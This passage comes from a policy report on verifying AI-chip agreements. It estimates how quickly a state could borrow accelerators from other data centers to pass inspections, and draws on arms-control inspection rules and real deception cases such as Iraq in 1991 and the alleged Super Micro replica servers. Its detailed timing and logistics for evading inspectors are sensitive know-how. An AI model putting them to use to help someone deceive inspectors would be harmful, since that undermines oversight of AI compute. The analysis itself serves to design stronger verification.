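| 2,000 chips in liquid-cooled racks | 13 hours | 15 hours | 23 hours | 29 hours |
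| 6,000 chips in liquid-cooled racks | 37 hours | 39 hours | 59 hours | 77 hours |

With relief drivers, a 1,000 km trip could take about 14 hours, which would add 13 hours to every figure. The last column excludes testing, which could take from a few hours to several days.

Over short distances, the number of workers limits the speed of a move. In the first row, workers fill about one truck an hour, so one loading dock could keep up and more trucks would not help. Doubling the workers at both ends would cut the time for mounted servers from eight hours to about five, if the aisles have room for them all. Over 1,000 km, the drive takes most of the time, and the same extra workers would cut the total only from 21 hours to 18. Reconnection becomes the main burden when inspectors want to see liquid-cooled racks running, because it adds eight hours to the move. It adds only two for air-cooled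 servers.

The estimates are sensitive to the assumed pace. Mounted servers would take 16 hours instead of eight if every job took twice as long, and about five if every job took half as long, the same as with twice the workers. Moving 500 chips an hour, the rate used earlier, would take about 31 crews to remove servers and another 31 to mount them, or nearly 190 people, which a government could certainly find. A 12-hour warning would therefore be enough for a well-prepared state to move 2,000 accelerators from a nearby site and switch them on, if they were in air-cooled servers. Moving 6,000 in that time would require more workers, such as separate crews for each of three visited sites.

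A state could save more time by preparing in advance. If it kept 250 servers packed on trucks 50 km from the site, the crates could be in the storeroom about two hours after the warning and the servers in racks after about seven. It could also borrow from several sites at once. If nine nearby sites each packed 28 servers with crews of the same size, the crates could arrive and be unloaded in about three hours instead of seven. Mounting the servers would still bring the total to about eight hours, because all 250 have to go into racks at the same place. Inspectors who give only a few hours' notice therefore gain a lot by refusing to count servers in crates, except those in declared stores.

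### Whether a burst of movement would stand out

Data centers routinely replace accelerators, so a delivery truck is not suspicious in itself. Cui and colleagues give the best available indication of the normal rate. The center they studied replaced four A100s in 895 days and two H100s in 146 days. Avellar and Grunewald convert this to about 0.45 percent a year across 1,056 accelerators, and cite it to argue that owners could easily remove a few chips when officials ask for them.

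At the same rate, a site with 10,000 accelerators would replace 45 a year, less than one a week. A loan of 2,000 would equal about 44 years of replacements. Even if staff sent away the whole server each time a chip failed, only 360 accelerators would leave in a year. The rate rests on only six replacements, but the contrast is large enough that it does not have to be exact. The two H100s alone imply a rate of about 0.8 percent a year. The center's machines also ran well below capacity for at least part of the study, and more heavily used accelerators may fail more often.

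Operators also move hardware when nothing has failed. Hundreds of servers may arrive within a few days when an operator opens a new hall or replaces an old generation of chips. A state could schedule real deliveries around an expected inspection or describe borrowed servers as an upgrade. The return journey is harder to explain, because new servers do not normally leave a day or two after the inspectors do. Cameras and gate checks matter because someone would have to see both journeys to notice the loan.

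Smaller loans are easier to hide. In the example of three sites with 100 accelerators each, the state needed only three servers per visit, which would fit in a van and attract no attention on the road. The arrival of 24 accelerators at once would still look unusual in the records, because a site of that size would replace only about one every two years.

### What each move costs the state

Borrowed accelerators do no useful work while they are being moved. If each monthly inspection takes 2,000 of them out of use for three days, the state loses about 1.7 million accelerator-hours a year. The 20,000 accelerators it has diverted in the ten-site example can provide about 175 million accelerator-hours a year, so the idle time offsets only about 1 percent of the gain. The true loss may be several times larger, because removing a few hundred accelerators can interrupt a job that runs across thousands,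 but it would still be small.

Breakage is harder to estimate, and the manuals contain no failure rates for servers moved by truck. Cui and colleagues note that when a computer loses contact with an accelerator, the cause is often a loose connection between the accelerator and the motherboard. Jolting could plausibly make such faults more common. But if 1 percent of the 250 borrowed servers failed to start, only two or three machines would be down, fewer than the eight that might be out of service on an ordinary day, so inspectors would have no reason to be suspicious. Repeated moves would gradually wear out connectors and coolant fittings, and that damage would be expensive in liquid-cooled racks.

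Secrecy is probably the biggest difficulty. To be ready at all ten sites, a state would need 600 people, 60 per site, plus drivers and managers. Many could believe a cover story the first time. Drivers might never learn what they were carrying, and technicians often receive urgent orders without an explanation. But the technicians who mount the servers before each inspection and remove them afterwards would soon see the pattern, and so would customers and researchers whose computing jobs kept stopping at the lending sites.

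## Treaty practice: notice, movement freezes and counting several sites at once

A well-prepared state could bring 2,000 accelerators to a nearby data center and switch them on in about ten hours. Inspectors could counter this by arriving sooner, keeping borrowed chips out of the site until the inspection begins, or counting chips at several sites at once. Arms-control treaties and nuclear inspections offer precedents for each approach. But negotiators wrote those rules for missiles, bombers, chemical weapons and uranium, which can be harder or easier to move than servers.

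### A New START inspection, hour by hour

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited their long-range nuclear weapons. Each country could inspect the other 18 times a year. Ten of these visits, called Type One, were to bases with missiles, submarines or bombers in service. The other eight, called Type Two, were to places such as storage depots, repair plants and test ranges.

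The inspecting country had to announce its team at least 32 hours before it landed. The announcement named the airport but not the site. The treaty's *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty* covers much of what came next. Within four hours of landing, the team told its hosts which site it would inspect. Within an hour of that, the hosts had to stop missiles, mobile launchers, and any closed vehicle or container large enough to hold one from leaving the site. They had 24 hours from when the team named the site to bring the inspectors there. The table shows a case in which the inspecting country gives the minimum notice and both sides use all the time the rules allow.

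| Hours before or after the team names the site | Event | What the host knows |
|---|---|---|
| 36 before | The inspecting country announces its team | The airport |
| 4 before | The team lands | The airport |
| 0 | The team names the site | The site |
| 1 after | The host stops removals from the site | The site |
| 24 after | The team reaches the site | The site |

The last 24 hours of this timetable are more useful than the first 36 to a state that needs to fill a gap. Early notice lets it call in crews and pack servers, but it can't tell the drivers where to go until the team names the site. The annex allows the team to postpone naming the site by up to 12 hours if somebody has tampered with the radiation detectors stored at the airport. That delay would not help the state either, because it still wouldn't know where to send the servers.

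Notice of arrival becomes dangerous if the choice of airport leaves only a few possible sites, because the state can then use the 36 hours to fill them all. An agreement on chips could avoid this by letting a team travel to any site from any airport.

The earlier START I treaty, in force from 1994 to 2009, gave the host less time to get inspectors to a site once they had named it. Its *Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities* required 16 hours' notice of arrival. In a routine check of declared numbers, the inspectors named the site no more than 24 hours after landing, and at most sites the host then had nine hours to bring them there. By the estimates in the previous section, nine hours is enough to mount 2,000 borrowed accelerators in racks 50 km away, but not quite enough to switch them on. In 24 hours, a state could mount 6,000.

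Some START I rules would have made borrowing easier. A team could visit several sites on one trip but could not choose any site twice, and it could make at most two routine data checks a year at one facility. Under such rules, a state with missing chips could freely lend chips from a site the team had just left. An agreement on chips should allow immediate return visits.

The United States and Russia carried out more than 300 inspections under New START, so its timetable was well practiced, but none has taken place since the pandemic interrupted them in March 2020. Russia blocked inspections in August 2022, and the United States found it in violation the following January. President Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START Fact Sheet* (2017, since updated). The treaty's term ended in February 2026,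 five years after the extension described in the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty*. A state that does not want inspectors to count its chips could also refuse to admit them. Borrowing chips from another site would be attractive because, unlike a refusal, it would not alert the other side.

### A freeze that stops departures but not arrivals

The freeze in the New START annex forbids the host to remove missiles and launchers from the chosen site, but includes no general ban on bringing them in. This suits a treaty that sets upper limits, because a country that cheated would have more missiles than it declared and would want to move the extra ones out. A state that has diverted chips has too few and needs to bring some in, and a word-for-word copy of the New START freeze would still give it up to 24 hours to do so. Banning arrivals as well would cut that to one hour, provided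 that somebody could enforce the ban before the inspectors arrived.

New START had other protection against borrowed missiles besides the movement freeze. Each missile carried a unique identifier, and inspectors could read those on the spare missiles that were at a site when the freeze began. The countries also had to notify each other when they moved missiles, launchers or bombers. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* explains that identifiers and movement notices together help inspectors count every weapon. Without such records for chips, inspectors would have to rely more on the freeze.

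Exit controls in the Chemical Weapons Convention also focus on vehicles leaving a site. A member may demand a "challenge inspection" at a suspicious site in another member's territory. Within 12 hours after the inspectors land, the host must start recording every vehicle that leaves the site. Once at the site, the inspectors can watch the exits themselves, keep traffic logs and take photographs. These measures address the kind of escape that Iraq attempted in 1991, when trucks carried nuclear equipment out of a site while inspectors waited to enter. But the convention exempts arriving vehicles from inspection, so a truck full of borrowed servers could drive in. As far as public records show, no member has ever requested a challenge inspection, so this exit monitoring has never been used in a real one.

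Chips are also much easier to move unnoticed than missiles. A Minuteman III, the main American land-based missile, weighs about 36 tonnes, roughly as much as the 250 servers that hold 2,000 accelerators. The missile is 18 meters long and needs a special transporter, but the servers fit into six ordinary trucks, or into dozens of vans if the state wants to be careful.

This difference in size affects what guards would have to search during a freeze. Under START I, inspectors could ignore a container unless its length, width and height were each at least 97 percent of the corresponding dimension of the item they were looking for. Few vehicles at a missile base can hold a missile, but almost any delivery van can hold a 90-centimeter server. Guards at a data center would therefore have to open nearly everything that arrives, including food deliveries and repair crews' toolboxes.

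A movement freeze would disrupt a data center less than it disrupted a missile base. During a freeze, New START stopped submarines from leaving port and ground crews from changing the weapons on bombers. Chips don't need to move to work, and an operator could leave failed ones out of service for a day while the site accepted no hardware deliveries. The treaty's annex exempts work to resolve emergencies, and a chip agreement would need a similar exception for failed pumps and power supplies, with inspectors checking what comes in, either in person or by camera.

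Negotiators could also freeze departures from all the other declared sites. This would block loans even if nobody was yet watching the gate of the site that inspectors had chosen, but it would be hard to enforce with few people. In the ten-site example, if all nine other sites lent chips, one observer at any of them could see the trucks leave. But if a single site supplied all 2,000 chips, an observer placed at random among the nine would have only a one-in-nine chance of being at the right one. A freeze on departures also wouldn't cover spare chips at a secret site, which only a ban on arrivals could keep out.

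### How much warning nuclear inspectors give

When the IAEA announces a routine inspection, it names the facility. The notice period is therefore also how long the facility has to prepare, unlike the 32-hour notice period in New START. The IAEA must give at least 24 hours' notice at facilities that handle plutonium or uranium enriched to more than 5 percent, and at least a week at others. It may carry out some routine inspections without notice.

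A week would be far too long for chips. Even the slowest transfer estimated in the previous section, 6,000 accelerators in fully connected liquid-cooled racks, would take 77 hours before cluster tests. Spent reactor fuel is harder to move because it is so radioactive that it has to travel in heavily shielded casks, which need special cranes. Fresh fuel is a better comparison for chips, because an assembly for a typical power reactor weighs several hundred kilograms and can travel on an ordinary truck.

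The two-hour notice that Baker describes applies only at sites IAEA inspectors are already visiting. It comes from the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives the IAEA access to more places than its ordinary inspections do. The IAEA must normally give at least 24 hours' notice for this "complementary access." It can shorten that to two hours, or less in exceptional circumstances, when it wants to see another place on a site where it is already inspecting or checking the facility's design. The rule does not let inspectors arrive at a distant site two hours after naming it.

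An equivalent rule for chips would still be useful on a large campus with several data halls. Otherwise, a crew could wait until inspectors had counted the first hall, then wheel its servers through a service corridor to the second. To address this problem, START I let inspectors stand at every building exit large enough for a missile to pass through, and nothing could leave during the inspection until they had checked it or waived the check. At a data center, inspectors would have to watch smaller doors too.

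### Mailbox declarations and a minimum holding time

The IAEA has developed short notice random inspections to counter borrowing at plants that make reactor fuel. The operator sends current records of its stock and production to an electronic "mailbox". Inspectors then arrive on a random date, at short notice, and compare the plant with the latest entries. Because the operator submits its records before it knows whether anyone will come, it can't adjust them to suit the visit. It also keeps newly reported items at the plant for an agreed period, so that inspectors have a chance to see any of them before the items leave. The inspections are also meant to cover all transfers of nuclear material within the country.

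Baker also proposed a minimum holding time for AI chips, which would require a chip that arrived at a data center to stay there for a set period. But a holding time that begins only on arrival leaves a gap.

Suppose the holding period is 72 hours, and 20 accelerators have been at site A for a month. Inspectors count them there at noon on Monday. The accelerators have already met the holding period, so the state can legally drive them to site B that evening. If inspectors visit B at noon on Tuesday, they will count the same 20 again. The accelerators must then stay at B until Thursday evening and cannot reach site C for a count on Wednesday, so the rule reduces three counts of the same chips to two.

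Inspectors could close the gap by counting only chips that have been at a site for 72 hours. The chips that arrived at B on Monday evening would not count there until Thursday evening. No chip could then legitimately count at two sites that inspectors visited within three days of each other. One team visiting the sites in turn could achieve much of what several teams would by visiting them all at the same time.

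This works only if inspectors can tell how long a particular chip has been at a site. If the mailbox records serial numbers, a state would find it difficult to list the same accelerator at both A and B, because the entries would contradict each other. But if it records only totals, the state could report 100 accelerators at each site every day, whatever the sites held, and inspectors would have to rely on arriving while some of the chips were elsewhere.

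The burden on honest operators would be small. A fuel plant that holds its products for inspection delays their delivery to customers, but a data center can use its chips throughout the holding period. The rule would mainly inconvenience companies that lease servers for short periods or move them often, and negotiators could create a separate category of declared mobile stock for those servers.

### Counting at several places at once

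The IAEA's simultaneous inspections are the closest existing practice to a joint count of data centers. Inspectors visit two or more facilities at the same time, or within a short period, so that the facilities can't show them the same material twice. According to the IAEA, the facilities may be of the same type, such as reactors that use the same kind of fuel assembly, or may handle the same material at different stages. Grouping sites by type would suit chips well, because only sites with the same hardware can lend one another chips to replace missing ones. At fuel plants, short-notice random inspections may replace simultaneous ones, which suggests that inspectors who can arrive quickly and unpredictably don't always need to visit every site at the same time.

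Under START I, each country could use satellites to count the other's mobile missile launchers in several places without sending a team to each. For 15 years, either country could ask the other to display part of its launcher force. Those launchers then had to stand in the open or halfway out of their garages, with the garage roofs open. This method offers little help with chips, which sit indoors and look much like other computer equipment. Moving thousands of servers into a parking lot for a satellite photograph would interrupt their work for hours and could damage them.

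Mobile missiles are hardest to count when they leave their bases for an exercise. START I therefore let inspectors visit up to 40 percent of the bases involved, chosen at random, once the exercise was over. They had to visit at least one base for each type of missile that took part. Under the inspection protocol, teams had to name their sites within 48 hours of the announcement that the exercise had ended, or within four hours of landing if that came sooner. The hosts then had nine hours to get them there, so inspectors could be at all the chosen bases within 57 hours of the announcement. The protocol does not show how often either country used this right.

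Applied to ten data centers, a 40 percent rule would allow four visits at nearly the same time. The state would have to borrow 8,000 chips, which it has, and 57 hours would give crews working at the four sites in parallel plenty of time. A missile launcher can drive away, so it is quicker to move than a data hall full of servers, but it is also much easier to see. The 40 percent rule would be useful for chips only if inspectors arrived within hours of naming the sites.

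Honest owners also move things, and the START I rules for bombers dealt with this difficulty. A bomber can fly to another base in an hour or two, faster than a crew can move and install a rack. Before an inspection team left for a bomber base, the host had to say if fewer than 70 percent of the base's aircraft would be there during the first 20 hours of the inspection. The team could then choose another site or cancel the visit without it counting against the annual quota. If the team went ahead, the host had to name the airfield where each absent bomber in the country would be.

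A similar rule for chips would require a state to say where any absent accelerators were before inspectors set out. Inspectors could then send a second team to that location while the first team counted the accelerators still on site. The state would have to account for absent chips early, and borrowing chips from the second site would become risky. The inspectors' right to choose another site would need more care, because a state could report large absences at a site it wanted them to avoid.

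The most elaborate plan for a simultaneous count never got beyond the design stage. In the late 1970s, the United States wanted to protect 200 new MX missiles by hiding them among 4,600 concrete shelters in Nevada and Utah, with a separate group of 23 shelters for each missile. Soviet planners would not have known which shelter to attack, but they needed some assurance that the other 22 were empty. The designers proposed removable ports in the shelter roofs, which crews could open to let satellites see inside the whole group. President Reagan abandoned the scheme in 1981.

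The MX design relied on confinement as well as on the simultaneous view. Each missile would have stayed within its own group of shelters, and barriers would have made it difficult to bring in another unseen. An MX missile weighed almost 90 tonnes, so a transporter and a road strong enough to carry it would have been conspicuous in the desert. Confining chips to one region would be harder, since they can travel on any highway. A rule allowing a certain type of rack in only three or four places would still help inspectors.

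### Inspectors needed for 3, 10 or 30 sites

START I limited most inspection teams to ten people and required subgroups to have at least two. A small team for a data center could therefore have four inspectors, with one pair checking racks and another watching the gates during a single working day. A team of ten would have two pairs at the racks and two pairs taking turns at the gates, plus a leader and an interpreter. The numbers below assume these team compositions, but a campus with many entrances would need more people.

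| Data centers visited on one day | Teams of four | Teams of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 inspectors | 30 inspectors |
| 10 | 40 inspectors | 100 inspectors |
| 30 | 120 inspectors | 300 inspectors |

The smaller team would do reasonably well. Suppose a site declares 10,000 accelerators, 1 percent are missing, and a pair of inspectors needs five minutes to find and check each randomly chosen position. In eight hours, one pair could check 96 positions and would have about a 62 percent chance of finding at least one missing accelerator. Two pairs would have about an 86 percent chance. The IAEA commonly plans its samples for a detection probability of 20, 50 or 90 percent, depending on the case. Under its formula, a 90 percent chance would require 228 checks, which would take two pairs about nine and a half hours.

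Inspecting sites simultaneously increases the number of inspectors needed at one time. If teams of ten visited 30 sites simultaneously for one day every month, they would spend 3,600 person-days a year at data centers. The IAEA defines a person-year of inspection as 300 person-days, so this is only 12 person-years of work on site. But the agreement would need 300 inspectors on each inspection day, more than the 280 that the IAEA had in 2021.

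Few of those people would have to be full-time inspectors. START I let each country keep a list of up to 400 approved inspectors from which to draw its teams. An agreement on chips could use engineers who had other jobs for most of the year, though the parties would have to train and vet them in advance. START I also required at least two members of each team to speak the host country's language. Under that rule, thirty teams would need at least 60 people who spoke the language and had enough technical knowledge to recognize a substituted server.

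The host could learn of a surprise count from the inspectors' travel arrangements. Notice under START I included the inspectors' names, so a host that received a list of 300 would know that a very large count was coming. If it had many more than 30 declared data centers, it still would not know which ones would be inspected, but a country with exactly 30 would know that it had to fill them all. Inspectors who lived in the country and regularly traveled in groups of varying size would reveal less and could reach sites sooner.

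Annual quotas limit how often inspectors could count several sites at once. New START's 18 visits a year would allow three simultaneous inspections on each of six days, or ten on one day and eight single visits later. They would not cover 30 sites even once. Negotiators who wanted a nationwide count would need to set a separate allowance for it, so that it did not use up the year's visits.

A reasonable plan would combine rare counts of every site at once with frequent random visits to one or a few sites. The state could not safely empty a site after a full count, because a small team might return the next morning.

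### Cost, secrecy and disrupted work

Cost is probably the weakest objection to simultaneous counts. If each inspector's trip cost $10,000, sending 300 inspectors every month would cost $36 million a year. Thirty sites with 10,000 accelerators each would hold about $9.4 billion worth of chips at the price Scher and colleagues give for H100s, so a year of inspections would cost about 0.4 percent of the chips' value. Finding and keeping qualified inspectors could be harder than paying them.

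Secrecy is a more serious problem. An inspector inside a data center could learn how a company arranges its network, what hardware it has bought and perhaps who its customers are. Military or intelligence agencies may use some of the machines. If 30 teams inspected sites on the same day, many more outsiders would see such things than if sites were inspected one at a time, and some of them might be spies.

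Arms-control negotiators had the same worry about nuclear weapons and limited what inspectors could see. Under START I, inspectors could speak to staff only through their escorts, who also took any photographs. New START let the host put soft covers over the weapons on a bomber, as long as inspectors could still count them. The IAEA's managed access procedure lets a state protect commercial or other sensitive information, but the state may not prevent inspectors from doing their job.

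A data center could similarly cover its cabling, switch off its screens and leave only the serial labels visible. These preparations would also give the state time to bring in servers, so inspectors should control the gates before any covering begins, and the agreement should limit how long the preparations can take. START I allowed one hour for the safety briefing and other preliminaries after a team arrived.

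Data center operators would also object to losing computing time. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, US Defense Secretary Robert Gates told Congress that New START inspections would place a lighter burden on the people who ran American nuclear forces. START I forbade inspectors to hamper or delay work at a facility unless the treaty specifically allowed it, and it normally limited an inspection to 24 hours, which could be extended by eight.

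For chips, the loss depends on whether a check stops the machine. Reading a label on the front of a running server would take almost no computing time. If inspectors had to take 228 eight-accelerator servers out of use for half an hour each, the site would directly lose 912 accelerator-hours, or about 0.4 percent of what a site with 10,000 accelerators can provide in a day. The loss could be much larger if removing one server halted a training run across the whole site. Operators usually save the state of a long run at intervals, so they could pause it at the next save and resume it after the check. But even a short pause at 30 sites on one day would lose a lot of computing time if they were all working on the same run, and telling operators about the pause in advance would also tell them that inspectors were coming.

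## Cases in which goods were moved or replaced before an inspection

Negotiators wrote rules on notice and movement because they expected cheating, but there are few public examples of cheating under the treaties. In other inspections, Iraq drove nuclear equipment away from inspectors in 1991, and an American retailer inflated its annual stock count with borrowed merchandise in 1987. More recently, US prosecutors accused three people of arranging for inspectors to see replica AI servers after the real ones had gone to China. Public records show no case so far in which real AI chips were borrowed for an inspection.

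### Iraq, June 1991: nuclear equipment on the move

After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to declare everything it had that could help make nuclear weapons, and asked the IAEA to check. In its first declaration, on April 18, 1991, Iraq denied having any nuclear material usable in weapons. In a second, nine days later, it admitted to some material and facilities that the IAEA had not known about. The inspectors had to find out what Iraq had still not declared, and above all whether it was secretly enriching uranium.

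*IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992) is an insider's account of the inspections. When the first team reached the Tuwaitha nuclear center in May, bombing had already wrecked it. Somebody had then stripped the buildings of equipment, damaged some of them further and scattered debris from elsewhere to cover the traces. Reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs outside the site as soon as the team had gone. The discs were magnets for machines that enrich uranium.

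A second team, led at first by Maurizio Zifferero and from June 26 by David Kay, arrived on June 22 to find the magnets. On June 23 it went to a military site at Abu Ghraib, near Baghdad, where they were thought to be, but soldiers turned it away. The team got in on June 26, after protests at the highest level, and found no trace of the magnets. Even if Iraq had no notice of the visit, the refusal gave it three days to empty the site. Three days would also be enough for nearly all the short-distance chip transfers estimated earlier.

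On June 28 the inspectors tried again, this time at a military camp in Falluja. They arrived at the gate without telling anyone where they were going, and soldiers again refused to let them in. Meanwhile, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving through a rear exit. Two others followed it by car onto a motorway and found nearly a hundred heavy vehicles loaded with the equipment. Iraq had packed in such a hurry that some of the cargo was uncovered and several trucks had stalled. Soldiers fired into the air and tried to seize the inspectors' cameras, according to Wireless File's *U.N. to Send Special Mission to Baghdad* (1991), a US government news report from the same day, but the inspectors kept their photographs.

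According to the IAEA's *Rapport global sur les deux premières inspections des capacités nucléaires de l'Iraq* (1991), the chief inspector had already ordered Iraq to move nothing until the inspections were over, but this ban was not enough. The team also needed people at the rear exit before it asked to enter at the front, but it had none there and only 18 members for the whole country.

The order was still useful because, once it was in force, driving the trucks away was a violation whatever they carried. The Security Council decided the same day to send a delegation to Baghdad, and on July 7 Iraq handed over a list of equipment and its locations. Most of it was buried at sites across the desert. A ban on deliveries to a data center could work the same way. A photograph of a truck going in would be evidence of a violation, and inspectors would not have to prove that it carried servers.

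Iraq was removing forbidden items, whereas a borrower has to bring servers in. Filling a building is more work than emptying it, and a hall of half-connected machines would look as suspicious as an uncovered truck. The inspectors at Falluja could photograph Iraq's forbidden equipment on the road. A borrower that finishes in time is safer than Iraq was, because the borrowed servers are legal and are where the state said they would be.

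Iraq also left behind things that it could not load onto trucks. At Al Hamath, close to Tuwaitha, the IAEA found two workshops that were undamaged by the war. Iraqis had stripped them to the walls and even removed parts of the concrete floor. An escort said the army had repaired trucks there, and the Iraqis later called it a machine shop. Neither explanation fitted the electricity supply of more than a megawatt, the large cooling system and a crane that had become strongly magnetized. A large power supply and cooling system would also make a secret data center hard to disguise, but they are of little help in detecting borrowing, because a declared data center is supposed to have them.

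### Super Micro, 2024 to 2025: replicas in a warehouse

Exporters need a US license to send advanced AI chips to China, so when a manufacturer sells servers to a buyer elsewhere in Asia, its compliance staff and the US Commerce Department may want to check that the buyer still has them. In March 2026, prosecutors charged three people linked to Super Micro with conspiring to defeat such checks: co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, Ruei-Tsang Chang, who was a manager in Taiwan, and contractor Ting-Wei Sun.

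The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use, and sent many of them on to China in unmarked boxes. At least $510 million worth allegedly went there between late April and mid-May 2025. That sum would buy about 16,000 H100s at the price Scher and colleagues give, or fewer chips if the servers held newer, more expensive models.

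The manufacturer audited the buyer in August 2025, and a Commerce Department officer inspected its stock in December. The Department of Justice does not say how much notice the buyer had of either visit. Before the December inspection, Sun and another broker allegedly had time to unpack replicas, label them as the missing servers and repack them. Prosecutors say the conspirators used thousands of these non-working replicas, and used some of them at both the audit and the inspection, which would mean the audit had not exposed them.

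The conspirators allegedly manipulated the inspectors as well as the hardware. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, a summary of the indictment, reports that the manufacturer's compliance team held up shipments and began audits as the orders grew. Chang allegedly responded by arranging a "friendly" auditor and helping to produce false leases for data center space. The Next Web's *The dummy server and the chip war* adds that, according to prosecutors, one auditor was enjoying the buyer's hospitality when he should have been at an inspection.

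The Department of Justice says surveillance footage shows Sun and the broker preparing the replicas, but it did not say in its announcement what first alerted investigators. Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026, to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he pleaded under a deal with prosecutors and awaits sentencing in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang has not appeared in court. Super Micro is not a defendant and called the alleged conduct a breach of its policies in a statement quoted in *Supermicro’s cofounder was just arrested for allegedly smuggling $2.5 billion in GPUs* (Gerut, 2026).

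Switching on a few randomly chosen servers would probably have exposed the replicas. Inspectors could also have refused to accept servers in storage. A buyer should have a good explanation for keeping expensive machines in boxes for months while other companies wait for theirs.

Neither measure would necessarily stop a state from borrowing servers from its other data centers. The alleged conspirators had a reason to use replicas. A trading company whose real servers have gone to China has no other data centers to borrow from, and no competitor would lend it thousands of machines. A state with ten large sites would have plenty of working servers to show, so inspectors would need attestation or some other proof of each server's identity.

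### Taiwan, 2025: a site check that allegedly never happened

A case in Taiwan suggests that cheating can be even simpler. Before approving an order for more than eight of their most advanced servers, Nvidia and Super Micro require their staff to visit the customer's site. In August 2026, prosecutors in the city of Keelung indicted eight people, including managers at the Taiwan offices of both companies, over an order for 130 of these servers. According to Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026), the data center named in the order did not have enough electricity or bandwidth for the servers. The defendants allegedly knew this, concealed it, and told Nvidia that the required check was complete.

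Nobody had to prepare for an inspection, so the amount of warning did not matter. Buyers in China received 74 of the servers, 50 of them through Indonesia, and the Taiwanese authorities seized the other 56. These are also allegations that no court has tested yet.

A check by someone with no stake in the sale might have stopped the order. For example, 130 servers could need almost 1.9 megawatts if each drew as much power as a DGX B200, and the electricity company would know whether the building had that much. An agreement on chips would also lack an independent check if it let a state's own officials certify that they had checked a site.

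### Crazy Eddie, 1987: borrowed merchandise in the annual count

The closest documented parallel to borrowing chips is the case of Crazy Eddie, an electronics chain. It had 40 stores around New York at its peak, according to the US stock market regulator, the SEC (1998). Like other retailers, it counted its stock at the end of each fiscal year. More stock made the company look healthier to investors, so its auditors needed to establish that the goods existed and belonged to Crazy Eddie. The date of the count was known in advance, which gave anyone who wanted to cheat months to prepare.

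Several members of the founding Antar family cheated in various ways. *SEC v. Antar* (Ackerman 1998), the judge's opinion in a civil case over the fraud, lists what Mitchell Antar admitted when he pleaded guilty in 1996. He had known that the count for 1987 was about $25 million too high because it included "temporarily borrowed merchandise." He and others had also added a smaller amount, $16 million to $18 million, by falsifying the count sheets.

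Eddie Antar, who ran the electronics retailer Crazy Eddie, admitted that he had about $2 million worth of merchandise delivered just before the end of fiscal 1986, with invoices falsely dated after it. The company could then count the goods in that year's inventory and record the bill in the next year. Two data centers could do something similar if the one borrowing servers logged them as soon as they arrived and the one lending them waited until after the inspection to log their departure.

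The fraud was exposed after the family lost control of the company in 1987. In his memoir *The Crazy Eddie Fraud*, Antar (2011), the former finance chief and a participant in the fraud, writes that the new managers found less stock than they expected. He also writes that one faction in a family feud sent an informant to the SEC, which opened its investigation that September.

Mitchell Antar's admission does not show who lent the merchandise or whether anyone counted it in two places. If it came from another business, counting it once would have raised Crazy Eddie's total, because none of it belonged there. If it came from another Crazy Eddie store, it could have raised the total only by appearing in both stores' counts, as the 20 accelerators did at sites A, B and C.

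Different rules would have stopped each of these. Counting all the stores at the same time would have exposed goods moved between them, but not goods borrowed from an outside lender. For chips, the equivalent of that lender is a stock that the state never declared. A surprise recount a week later would have exposed either scheme if the company had returned the goods by then. Counting only goods whose delivery record and invoice were dated well before the count would also have worked in both cases, provided that the auditors confirmed the dates with the supplier.

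### Why known cases are a biased sample

People know about these deceptions because they failed. A state or company that fills a gap, passes the inspection and returns the goods leaves nothing for a court or historian to find. The number of known cases is therefore very weak evidence of how often such tricks succeed. We would expect inspectors to expose three deceptions out of four attempts if they catch 75 percent, out of 30 if they catch 10 percent, or out of 300 if they catch 1 percent.

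The bias also runs in the other direction, because inspections that work well produce few stories. Some would-be cheats never try, and others may quietly correct their records when an inspector asks an awkward question. Crazy Eddie was brought down by a takeover and a family quarrel rather than by the auditors' count, but that does not show that counting is useless.

A government would also be harder to expose than the Antars or the alleged smugglers. Police can search a company's warehouse, prosecutors can offer an employee a lighter sentence for testimony, and new owners can examine the accounts. None of this is likely to happen to a government that cheats on its own territory. The small scale of private fraud is weak evidence of how much a state could move. Stocking a site with 2,000 borrowed accelerators would take only about six trucks, and Iraq gathered nearly a hundred trucks a few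 months after losing a war.

Iraq is the only government among these examples, but its situation was unusual. The Security Council had given inspectors powers that the United States or China would be unlikely to accept, and foreign governments were sharing what they saw from overhead surveillance. The stalled trucks also suggest that Iraq improvised. A state that joined an agreement on chips could rehearse for months and study Iraq's mistakes.

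The cases are more useful for testing a proposed inspection procedure than for estimating how often people cheat. The table shows four checks applied to the three kinds of deception.

| Check | Removal, as in Iraq | Replicas, as alleged in the Super Micro case | Borrowed goods, as at Crazy Eddie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors at every gate before the host knows of the visit | Yes | No, if the replicas are already inside | Only if the goods have not yet arrived |
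| Switching on a random sample | No | Yes | No |
| Surprise return visit | No | No, if the replicas stay | Yes, if the goods have gone back |
| Visiting several sites at once | Only if the hiding place is among them | No | Only if the lender is among them |

No single check would have exposed all three deceptions. In each case, the cheats did little more than they needed to pass the inspection. Objects that looked like servers were enough for a warehouse visit, while a stock count required real merchandise, but only on one day of the year. If inspectors insisted on seeing working chips, a state with enough of them would have reason to switch from using replicas to borrowing chips.

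Experiments could measure how often inspectors detect borrowed chips, which can't be worked out from the historical cases. A cooperative company could lend servers between two of its data centers before some inspections and not others, without telling the inspectors which. If the inspectors detected all of 20 such loans, we could be 95 percent confident that they would miss fewer than about 14 percent of similar ones. A government might hide a loan better than the company did, so the people staging the test should have time to prepare and a reward for avoiding detection.

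## Serial numbers: detecting a chip that appears at two sites

Inspectors who only count chips must arrive before the borrowed chips do to detect the borrowing. If they can identify individual chips, they can also detect it after the borrowed chips have arrived. They could record serial numbers at every site and look for any that appear twice. They could also require the state to commit to a site list, which gives the serial numbers at each site, and then ask to see particular chips on it.

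### Looking for repeats

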